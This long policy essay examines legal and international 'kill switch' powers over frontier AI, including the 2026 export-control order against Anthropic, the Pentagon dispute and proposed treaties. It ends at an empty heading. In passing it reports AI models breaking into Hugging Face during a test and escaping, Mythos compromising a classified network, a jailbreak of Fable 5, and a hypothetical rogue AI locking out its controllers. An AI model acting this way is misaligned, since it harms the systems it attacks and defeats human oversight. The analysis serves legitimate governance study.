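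Congress might also restrict what California can do. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would in its original form bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list doesn't include shutdown switches, but the bill could still interfere with a state switch that relied on incident reports. On November 19 one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a revised bill that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. The revised text had not appeared by the end of the month.

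The European Commission already has a power of this kind. Under the AI Act, it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Europe's power to withdraw a model from its market is a poor emergency switch, because a company could comply by cutting off its European customers while the model kept running elsewhere. The act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A break-in during an internal test, like the one in July, could therefore fall outside European law for much the same reason it could fall outside H.R. 9917.

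### Could attackers capture a required switch?

A Washington Examiner opinion piece on kill switches opens with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and locked out its controllers by changing the passwords on its servers. The piece argues that a switch meant to prevent such a disaster would cause one. If a law forces every company to build a switch that shuts down its AI, a hostile government or a criminal who captures that switch can shut down everything that depends on the AI.

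Critics of required switches point to the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Government agencies were to keep a copy of each chip's key so that investigators could listen in. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found that the data identifying the key had a checksum of only 16 bits. A user who tried at most 65,536 values could make the chip accept false data and encrypt a call that the government couldn't decode, and the plan soon collapsed.

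Blaze, however, showed that users could evade the government's access, not that criminals could take it over. A closer precedent came in 2024, when hackers linked to China broke into American phone companies and reportedly reached the systems for court-ordered wiretaps. A 1994 law had required the companies to make such wiretaps possible.

H.R. 9917 would avoid the worst version of this risk because it gives the government no key or remote control. The secretary would order the company to stop its system, and the company would keep the means of doing so. OpenAI has already built a central way to halt its research jobs, so a legal duty to have one would add little risk there. The objection is stronger against chips that need a license from a central authority, because a single break-in could disable many companies' equipment.

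Forged orders would remain a problem. An attacker who could impersonate the secretary might persuade a company to shut down a service that hospitals use. The bill has no procedure for checking that an order is genuine, although the secretary's rules could add one. The possibility that an AI could change its own passwords seems a better argument for putting the switch where the AI can't reach it than for having no switch.

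### Models that run in another country

When Britain's government refused a kill switch in September 2026, it gave a different reason: a national switch does little about a model running abroad. The headline of *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) gives the argument that Britain would remain exposed to systems "created in the US". Closing a British data center would not stop a model in Texas, and Britain would bear the cost of the closure.

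This is a good argument against relying on a British switch alone, but a weaker one against having a switch at all. Some dangerous systems will run on computers in Britain, including stolen or adapted copies of American models. A country with no power over its own data centers would also be a convenient place to run such systems.

A British clause of October 2026 concerns foreign AI firms, so it applies to the company rather than the data centre. How well any such rule works depends on what the firm could lose in Britain. An American company with British customers and staff will usually take a legal order seriously, but someone running stolen model weights in a third country has no reason to.

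The same argument is much weaker in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. An order under H.R. 9917 would go to the company, which could stop its model on rented servers both abroad and at home. That makes the American switch more useful, but a British hospital could lose its AI system because of a decision in Washington that no British official had any part in.

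### Vague triggers

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use these switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 answers the first two questions fairly well, since it names the secretary and lists the possible actions. It is weaker on when those actions would be justified. For instance, an official would have to decide whether a model had concealed an "intention", although researchers have no agreed way to establish that a model has one. The bill sets no standard of proof for such decisions.

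If the law is vague about what justifies a shutdown order, companies can't prepare for one, and an official can more easily use one to punish a company. But nobody can list every way an AI system might go wrong, and the events of July showed how easily a definition can miss a real incident. Congress could let the secretary order a pause of a few days on broad grounds and require a specific finding, with evidence, for anything longer. This would limit the harm from a mistaken order issued on broad grounds.

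### Free speech and due process

An AI company could also argue that a shutdown order violates its right to free speech. American courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as speech at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI.

Even if other courts disagree, the government could win. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, because the government's concern about data collection had nothing to do with what people said on the app. An order to stop a model that was breaking into computers would be easier to defend on those grounds than an order against a model that criticized the president. The free-speech objection may therefore help by giving companies a defense against the kind of order that the secretary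 shouldn't issue.

The due process objection is that a company would lose its business first and get a hearing later. Courts accept this in real emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors halt dangerous mining immediately, in part because the mine's operator could quickly ask for relief and then go to court. The government had five days to answer such a request, as it would under H.R. 9917. But under the mining law, a stop-work order also expired after 30 days unless there had been a public hearing. A company challenging an AI shutdown would probably have a weak case in the first week and a much better one after several months.

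### Stopping a system by withdrawing permission

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, argues that registration and licensing already offer legal ways to stop an AI system. If operating a system requires government permission, the government can withdraw that permission, as it does with airlines and doctors. In 2023, Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for large AI models.

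Licensing would solve some of the problems in H.R. 9917. The company would have to show that its system was safe enough to run, so officials wouldn't need to wait for an incident. The law could also forbid cloud providers from hosting an unlicensed system. In the case Colgan and colleagues describe, the owner of the rented computers would then have a legal duty to switch off the agent, even if its user earned very little money. Officials could also use a registry to find out whom to call.

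Revoking a license is a familiar legal method, but the United States has no general license for frontier models. If it created one, officials would gain influence over companies at every renewal as well as in emergencies, giving a president more opportunities to punish a company. Revocation would also have no direct effect on someone who stole a copy of a model and never had a license.

The activities a license could stop would depend on the stage at which a company needed it. A license to sell AI services would not have covered the unreleased research model that broke into Hugging Face, but a license to train or test such models would have.

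## How governments have used shutdown powers

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to take two frontier models offline. The US had no kill-switch law or licensing system for AI at the time, and that spring the lawyer Andrellos Mitchell had told TechRound that no government had the legal power to halt a frontier system "mid-deployment".

### The June order against Anthropic

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a government license to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two newest models. The requirement applied worldwide, including to foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg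 report carried by News Times. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

Dawn reports that Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains how the Commerce Department could stretch export rules to cover an AI model. The rules apply to information as well as goods, and showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also impose a license requirement on a single company by private letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

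The legal framework is weakest on whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user receives answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software, and in January the House passed a separate bill to extend them to remote access. Rozenshtein still considers the framework plausible on its face, partly because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone carry out a cyberattack.

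Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out at the time that the government had not published the order or its reasons. Most of what the public learned came from Anthropic, from leaks and from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. The order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computers. Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and the White House was concerned about Chinese access, according to RANE (2026). Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

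Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also do. According to Dawn, a person close to Anthropic told reporters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

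Whether the shutdown was worthwhile depends on who is right in this dispute. If hackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, which the government left running, withdrawing Anthropic's models prevented almost nothing. If Sacks was right, an interruption of less than three weeks may have been a small sacrifice. The little outside evidence favors Anthropic. The R Street Institute quoted a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings as saying that the testers had asked questions that "normal defenders would ask AI".

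Barring foreigners from access was also an odd remedy for a jailbreak, since American criminals could use it too. Lutnick probably restricted access by nationality because he had no power under export law to order a repair.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic had few ways to contest the order. It could apply for a license, but only to the department that had imposed the requirement. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the usual court review of agency actions, so to sue, Anthropic would probably have had to argue that Lutnick had violated the Constitution or exceeded his powers. Its customers had no formal role. The company complied, called the order a misunderstanding and negotiated.

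DW reports that in late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic added safeguards against the weakness Amazon had found. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

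The settlement went beyond the jailbreak. Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Lutnick used his restart authority to gain influence over models that didn't exist yet, which he might have struggled to get from Congress.

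### The argument over the order

Rozenshtein's main objection is that if Washington intends to treat frontier models as assets it can switch on and off, Congress has to provide meaningful standards and a defined process. This objection would apply whether or not the jailbreak was dangerous. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) similarly argues that officials use emergency export controls and private pressure because the United States has no trusted way to evaluate a frontier model's security risks and no proportionate remedies.

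Anthropic does not object to the power itself. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

The best defense of the order is that the officials had a credible warning and no better law to use. They couldn't ask Congress to write one while hackers might be using the jailbreak, and publishing the details could have taught more people how to use it. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis accepts that the order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern, though he thinks it may have been misguided or disproportionate. The government restored access once Anthropic added safeguards, as one would expect if the concern was sincere.

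Officials also had reason to worry about Mythos's hacking skills. In *The AI Kill Switch*, Ojha cites a report in The Economist that the head of the National Security Agency told Senator Mark Warner that Mythos had compromised "almost all" of a classified environment in a few hours during a test. Ojha cautions that this was probably a controlled test and that nobody has said what access the model started with. The test supports tighter controls on Mythos, but it provides little evidence about whether Amazon's jailbreak made Fable 5 dangerous.

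This defense justifies secrecy for the first day or two, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic got no written account of the problem, or why the public got no summary even after the repair. Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out a political motive. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills, and that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

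The shutdown also did harm outside Anthropic. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that it hurt the people who defend computers against attack, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors.

### The Pentagon and the fear of a supplier's switch

Hegseth was referring to a dispute in which the government feared that a company held the switch. The Pentagon had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. It allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

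In January 2026 Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's Amodei three days to accept it. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, excluding it from sensitive military systems, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the threatened designation treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the threat to invoke the Act treated it as essential to national security.

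Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Taken literally, the announcement might have shut down all of Anthropic, because Amazon, a military contractor, supplies much of its computing. The formal designation on March 3 was narrower.

Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, wrote the four-page memorandum behind the designation. He warned that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He was concerned partly because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

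Rita Lin, the federal judge in California who heard Anthropic's challenge to the designation, found that the company had no shutdown switch for the Claude models the Pentagon uses. Once Anthropic hands a model over to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't access, change or shut down the model, or see what anyone asks it. Anthropic can only supply a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon tests each model before using it. By the end of the case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect.

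Only the Pentagon and its contractors, then, can shut down military copies of Claude. If one went out of control, Anthropic couldn't stop it and might not find out. A military that wants this independence from its supplier has to be able to notice and stop failures by itself.

Two courts reached opposite results, partly because they applied different laws.

| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
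| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 3252, a procurement provision from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Ruling | August 27: the designation was unlawful | September 25: the designation stands, by two votes to one |
| View of the motive | Retaliation for criticizing the government | A response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

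Lin held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and its right to a hearing before being penalized. She pointed out that the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here." In May, government lawyers were defending the designation while officials worked out how to adopt Mythos, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

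The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that motive was irrelevant under the 2018 law. The judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using models "trapped in amber". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the ruling in detail. The majority had a point about suppliers' long-term influence, but shaping the next version is much slower than using a shutdown switch, and the Pentagon could keep running the old version while it looked for another supplier.

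Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, similarly arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

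A victory may come too late for Anthropic to win back the Pentagon's business. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon expected in September to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon by arguing that a supplier of critical AI shouldn't reserve control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a poor reason to forbid every military contractor from dealing with the company.

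### What internet shutdowns suggest

Two disputes between one administration and one company are a tiny sample. Governments have far more experience shutting down the internet, which they usually do by ordering telephone and internet companies to cut off a region or block a service.

The campaign group Access Now and its partners counted a record 313 internet shutdowns in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023, according to the group's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*. The shutdowns occurred in 52 countries, compared with 28 in 2016. The United States and Lithuania were among seven countries that appeared on the list for the first time in 2025, The Wire reports. Myanmar had at least 95 of the year's shutdowns, according to CADE's *Global internet shutdowns reach record high in 2025, report finds*.

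According to Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns*, armed conflict was the most common trigger for internet shutdowns in 2025, for the third year in a row. Shutdowns also clustered around elections and political tension. Officials often cited national security, and in Russia they pointed to drone attacks. Access Now (2026) calls national security a pretext, which is probably too sweeping, since some drones navigate over mobile networks. But a government can easily cite security for a shutdown that also silences its opponents.

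The Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the development of the internet, keeps a separate, smaller count of shutdowns. Its *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019–2025* lists 916 in 61 countries. Of these, 70.8% lasted a day or less and 95.4% ended within 30 days, leaving about 42 that lasted longer. The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, longer than at least seven in ten of these shutdowns.

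There is some evidence that shutdowns can backfire even when officials sincerely want to keep order. In a 2019 study of India, Jan Rydzak found that protests tended to turn violent during shutdowns, perhaps because peaceful protest needs more communication and planning. In 2016, the UN Human Rights Council condemned deliberate disruption of the internet (Internet Society, 2026), but the number of countries doing it has since nearly doubled.

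India gives the most reason to doubt that elections will keep an AI shutdown power in check. It holds competitive elections but accounts for almost half of the internet shutdowns on the Internet Society's list.

The comparison between internet shutdowns and AI shutdowns has serious weaknesses, however. Campaigners can count the shutdowns that happened but not the times officials considered one and decided against it, so their figures can't show how often a typical government abuses the power. An AI system, unlike an internet connection, might also attack people by itself, so a larger share of AI shutdowns could be justified.

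A government that wants to silence its critics also gains much less from withdrawing one AI model than from cutting off the internet. An internet shutdown stops protesters from talking to each other and hides what soldiers do to them, whereas people who lose one model still have their phones and other models. That could change if people come to depend on AI for news and organizing. Almost every government can give orders to a local telephone company, but very few have a frontier AI developer on their territory, so the record of internet shutdowns is most relevant to the United States and China.

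### Switching off everyone else's AI

A government could also use a shutdown switch to gain an advantage over its rivals. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, even in a democracy. Leaders who want to overthrow the constitution have always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI systems that do the same work might not refuse.

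Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a few people could get exclusive access to AI that is good at hacking, persuasion or military planning. They were mainly concerned with leaders who have better AI than everyone else. A leader with a shutdown switch could also get exclusive access by turning off everyone else's models, without having to build a better one.

Suppose a president declares an AI emergency a week before an election and orders all commercial models offline. The military's copies keep running because the developers have no access to them. Opposition parties, newspapers and courts lose tools they rely on, while the government can still use AI to search private messages or break into computers. A judge doesn't rule on the order until after the election.

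The June order had a harmless version of this selective effect when a few American cybersecurity firms got Mythos 5 back before anyone else. The reason was sensible, since those firms protect other people's computers. But it shows that an official who controls the restart can decide who has the most capable AI and for how long.

A plot like this would achieve little today. People can still run a newspaper or a court without frontier models, open-weight models would keep working, and a president would still need many people to cooperate. The risk will grow as AI takes over more of their work. Denying governments the switch wouldn't remove the risk, because a company could also withdraw its best model from the public and keep using it internally.

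As a safeguard, the law could require the government to stop its own copies of any model it orders offline. This would remove much of the advantage of switching off rivals' AI, but it could also take AI tools away from the people trying to contain a rogue system, so the law would need a narrow exception for them. Limits on how officials may use AI would also help, because a president gains less from switching off rivals' AI if the law prevents the government from using its own against the public. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes a debate over such limits, which the Anthropic dispute intensified.

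### The case for elected governments

Supporters of government control reply that somebody has to make the decision, and that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Hegseth wrote in February that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Lin considered the boycott he was defending unlawful, but the principle is sound. Shutting down a system or leaving a dangerous one running can impose large losses on people who never agreed to it, and a company's owners have no mandate to make that choice for everyone.

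Unlike companies, governments can also seize servers, arrest someone who is running stolen weights, and force a cloud provider to disconnect a customer. A company that discovers a stolen copy of its model has to ask a government for help.

Mike Litvinenko, a technology executive, told TechRound that AI companies should keep their own emergency stops, but that formal shutdown authority should belong to a public body with technical expertise, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight. This is close to what Amodei proposed. The disagreement between Anthropic and the government is therefore more about the rules for using this power than about who should have it.

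The legitimacy argument is also much stronger for a shutdown under a published law than for the one in June. Voters can't punish officials for a bad shutdown if nobody tells them why it happened. Congress, which is also elected, had never voted to let the commerce secretary withdraw an AI model from the public.

The argument is even weaker for users abroad, who can't vote American officials out. Europeans lost access to Fable 5 under the June order, even if Christakis is probably right that it wasn't meant as a kill switch against them.

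## Proposals for an international body with shutdown power

Some people want an international body to hold the switch, because a model that one country shuts down can keep running in another. Governments also distrust switches that other countries control, as China showed when it summoned Nvidia over claims that the company's chips could be remotely disabled.

A country that stops developing more powerful AI while others continue may gain little time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. PauseAI's campaign page *Building the Pause Button* explains that no country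 wants to stop first because a country that races ahead keeps most of the benefits, while the whole world shares the danger.

These proposals are arguments for an international halt to AI development. An international shutdown switch would have added little in July 2026, when OpenAI could stop its own models without permission from anyone abroad. It would matter much more if a government refused to stop a dangerous system in its territory.

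### From expert panels to a global switch

The early proposals were modest. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described four possible institutions: a commission to build scientific consensus, an organization to set safety standards, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint project for safety research. None could order a shutdown. The standards organization came closest, because it might also monitor compliance and control inputs such as chips, but Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult.

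Later designs go further. The table compares four of them.

| Design | Who decides | Who has a veto | How it learns of danger | Who carries out an order | If a state refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection agency | National regulators, checked by an international board | Nobody on the board, but five states at the UN Security Council | Remote checks on chips, audits of data centers | Companies, on their own government's orders | It can't import advanced chips |
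| Joint laboratory | Member governments, by an unspecified rule | Unspecified | Monitoring by regulators | The laboratory, and cloud providers elsewhere | Export controls on chips |
| Treaty to halt development | The US and China | Both | Inspectors, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers | The government where the computers are | Sanctions, then sabotage or military attack |
| ControlAI's kill switch | Each national leader | Nobody, but any leader can decline to act | Evidence that leaders send each other | Companies, on their own government's orders | Unspecified penalties |

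### An inspection agency like the IAEA

The most popular model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor whether countries follow them and help countries share the benefits of AI. National regulators would still approve or halt training in their own countries. The agency would reassure other governments that those regulators were doing their job, so its role would be more to check how they use shutdown power than to hold that power itself.

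Monitoring could begin remotely, with an auditor sending mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn nothing else about the work on the chip. Later, governments might let inspectors into data centers to check for tampering.

Critics object that AI gives inspectors too little to measure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material, while AI capabilities have no physical equivalent. Belfield replies that training has a large physical footprint. If past trends continue, the largest training run of 2030 will use 5 gigawatts, as much electricity as a city of a million people. That would help inspectors find data centers, but they would still have to work out whether the models inside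 are dangerous. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so a stolen copy would be much harder to find.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects other common criticisms: AI develops faster than institutions respond, private companies dominate it, and governments don't agree on its dangers the way they agreed on the dangers of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Belfield expects safety tests to supply the missing evidence of these dangers. But a test showing that a model is good at hacking can also make it more attractive to a military, so governments could agree on the results and still disagree about what to do.

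An agency that copied the IAEA would have a board of a few dozen governments, none with a veto. If a state ignored the board, enforcement would fall to the UN Security Council, as it does for the IAEA. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that the council's permanent members can block action against their allies. As permanent members, the United States and China could also protect their own AI developers.

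Belfield's alternative is to deny advanced chips to any state without a certified system of regulation. This could be a strong threat, because many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, while each item under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. PauseAI says the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines used for top-tier AI chips, can already disable those machines remotely, mainly in case someone invades Taiwan. However, denying a country new chips wouldn't stop a model running on chips it already has. The threat would also have little force against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and would become weaker against China as China's own chip industry improves.

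### One laboratory for the most dangerous work

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes banning everyone except a single international laboratory from training the most advanced AI. The United States proposed similar international control of atomic energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan. Under MAGIC, member governments would require cloud providers to block any other training run above 10^24 operations, and would restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Members would share the laboratory's scientific discoveries and, eventually, its profits.

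In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) adds an emergency switch with three parts. Regulators would monitor AI development for signs of catastrophe, an alarm system would alert MAGIC and other officials, and regulators would then halt training or withdraw a model from users. They would practice regularly to find out how long each step took. Drills would be worthwhile whoever held the switch. At OpenAI in September 2026, the alarm worked but the automatic shutdown failed, the kind of fault a drill might have revealed.

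As a monopoly, MAGIC would have no legal competitors, which would remove one of the main reasons not to stop. It would also have no shareholders pressing it to continue, although member governments waiting for medical breakthroughs might apply similar pressure.

The design is weakest on who would control the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues describe no council, voting rule or veto, and they leave political feasibility aside. If MAGIC's own model misbehaved, the laboratory would have to notice the problem and shut the model down itself, much as OpenAI did. No rival laboratory would have enough experience with similar models to spot its mistakes. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that varied research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. A network would help with oversight but make secrets harder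 to protect.

### A treaty to halt development

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls for a lasting, global and enforceable halt. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed of the four designs, with articles modeled on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

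The agreement sorts training runs by size:

- **Above 10^24 operations**, training is banned. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as many.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24**, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing before it starts.
- **Below 10^22**, anyone may train a model without permission. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach this limit.

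Limits on computing aren't enough by themselves, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the 10^24 limit could produce a model that would originally have needed 27 times as much computing. The agreement therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or training more efficient.

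An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and other powerful countries might join later. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work. If monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behavior, this body could order a pause to a training run, or to a class of runs, until it judged it safe to continue. In an emergency, the director-general could also tighten the limits for 30 days without waiting for the council.

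AI companies would have no seat on the international body. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, a page on the website of the MIRI-linked book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a plan that fails when Sam Altman refuses "is no plan at all". Companies shouldn't be able to veto an order against themselves, but whoever carries out the order would still need their technical knowledge to stop a system safely.

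But the draft gives a veto to the two countries with the most to lose from a pause. Each council member can overrule the technical body, so the United States could cancel a pause at an American company, and China could cancel one at a Chinese company. Either country could stop a run from starting by telling its inspectors not to approve it. Once both had approved a run, though, neither could be sure of stopping it. Scher and colleagues accept the vetoes because no agreement would work without both countries.

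Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared sites that inspectors could visit. Intelligence agencies would search for hidden chips, and whistleblowers could get asylum abroad. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* supports this approach, arguing that physical inspections can often replace verification technology that doesn't exist yet. But the council would have to agree unanimously to a surprise inspection of a suspicious site. China could therefore block one on its own territory, and the United States would then have to rely on its own spies.

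A country that broke the rules would first face sanctions and visa bans. If those failed or there was no time for them, any member with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centers. The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression, and the council would review it afterward. A nuclear-armed country seems unlikely to keep this promise while someone was bombing its data centers. Scher and colleagues treat military action as a last resort, and they think spelling out the threat would reduce the chance that anyone had to carry it out.

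The agreement would be a poor emergency switch for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it focuses on training and that controls on running models would have to be more invasive. The pause orders cover training runs, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The complaints procedure would also have been too slow. If China had complained on July 8, when the models got out, the United States would have had until July 13 to explain, and the models had broken into Hugging Face by then. MIRI could fairly reply that nobody would have built such models under its agreement. The agreement would work mainly by preventing emergencies, so it would depend on governments adopting it in time.

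Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist. They also list the drawbacks, including giving up useful AI, leaking secrets to inspectors and creating surveillance that an authoritarian government could abuse. They suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence between countries.

TIME published a proposal for a less restrictive Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Countries would stop only when public AI safety institutes judged that AI had come too close to loss of control. Developers could continue if they showed that the risk was below, for example, 0.002% a year, which the article gives as the accepted standard for nuclear reactors. This would allow much more useful AI than MIRI's treaty, but nobody can reliably show that the risk is that low, so the institutes would have to guess at it or stop almost everything.

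### ControlAI's international kill switch

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a simpler system. A national leader who finds evidence that an AI system is catastrophically dangerous would tell other leaders how much computing power was used to train it. Every country would then shut down all AI systems trained with close to that amount. The proposal is inspired by the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which lets the two governments reach each other quickly in a nuclear crisis.

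This could be much faster than the other designs because no council would have to meet. No country would have to let a foreign official shut down its computers, either. But every leader would have to be convinced that the warning was real. If one government thought it was a mistake or a trick, its systems would keep running, and other governments might then hesitate to switch off their own. An American warning that led China to shut down its best models would look suspicious in Beijing even if sincere.

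Training compute is also a crude guide to which systems are dangerous. A fault might come from one company's training method and be absent from other models of the same size. A shutdown based on compute would then cut off hospitals and businesses that used safe models. It might also miss a smaller, more efficient model with the same fault.

The best part of ControlAI's proposal is a regular rehearsal, in which all advanced AI services would shut down for five minutes every six months and anyone who didn't take part would be punished. This would test whether the switch works with only ten minutes of downtime a year. Anyone could check whether a public service such as ChatGPT had gone offline, but outsiders couldn't easily check military systems or unreleased research models, which rival governments would worry about most.

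ControlAI has also pursued a national switch, and its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes its work on the power over data centers that Britain's government refused. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, now puts more emphasis on prevention. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) wants countries to ban superintelligence at home and use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone outside the agreement who tries to build it. He expects satellites to spot the large data centers needed to build it, but warns that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

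### Deterrence by sabotage

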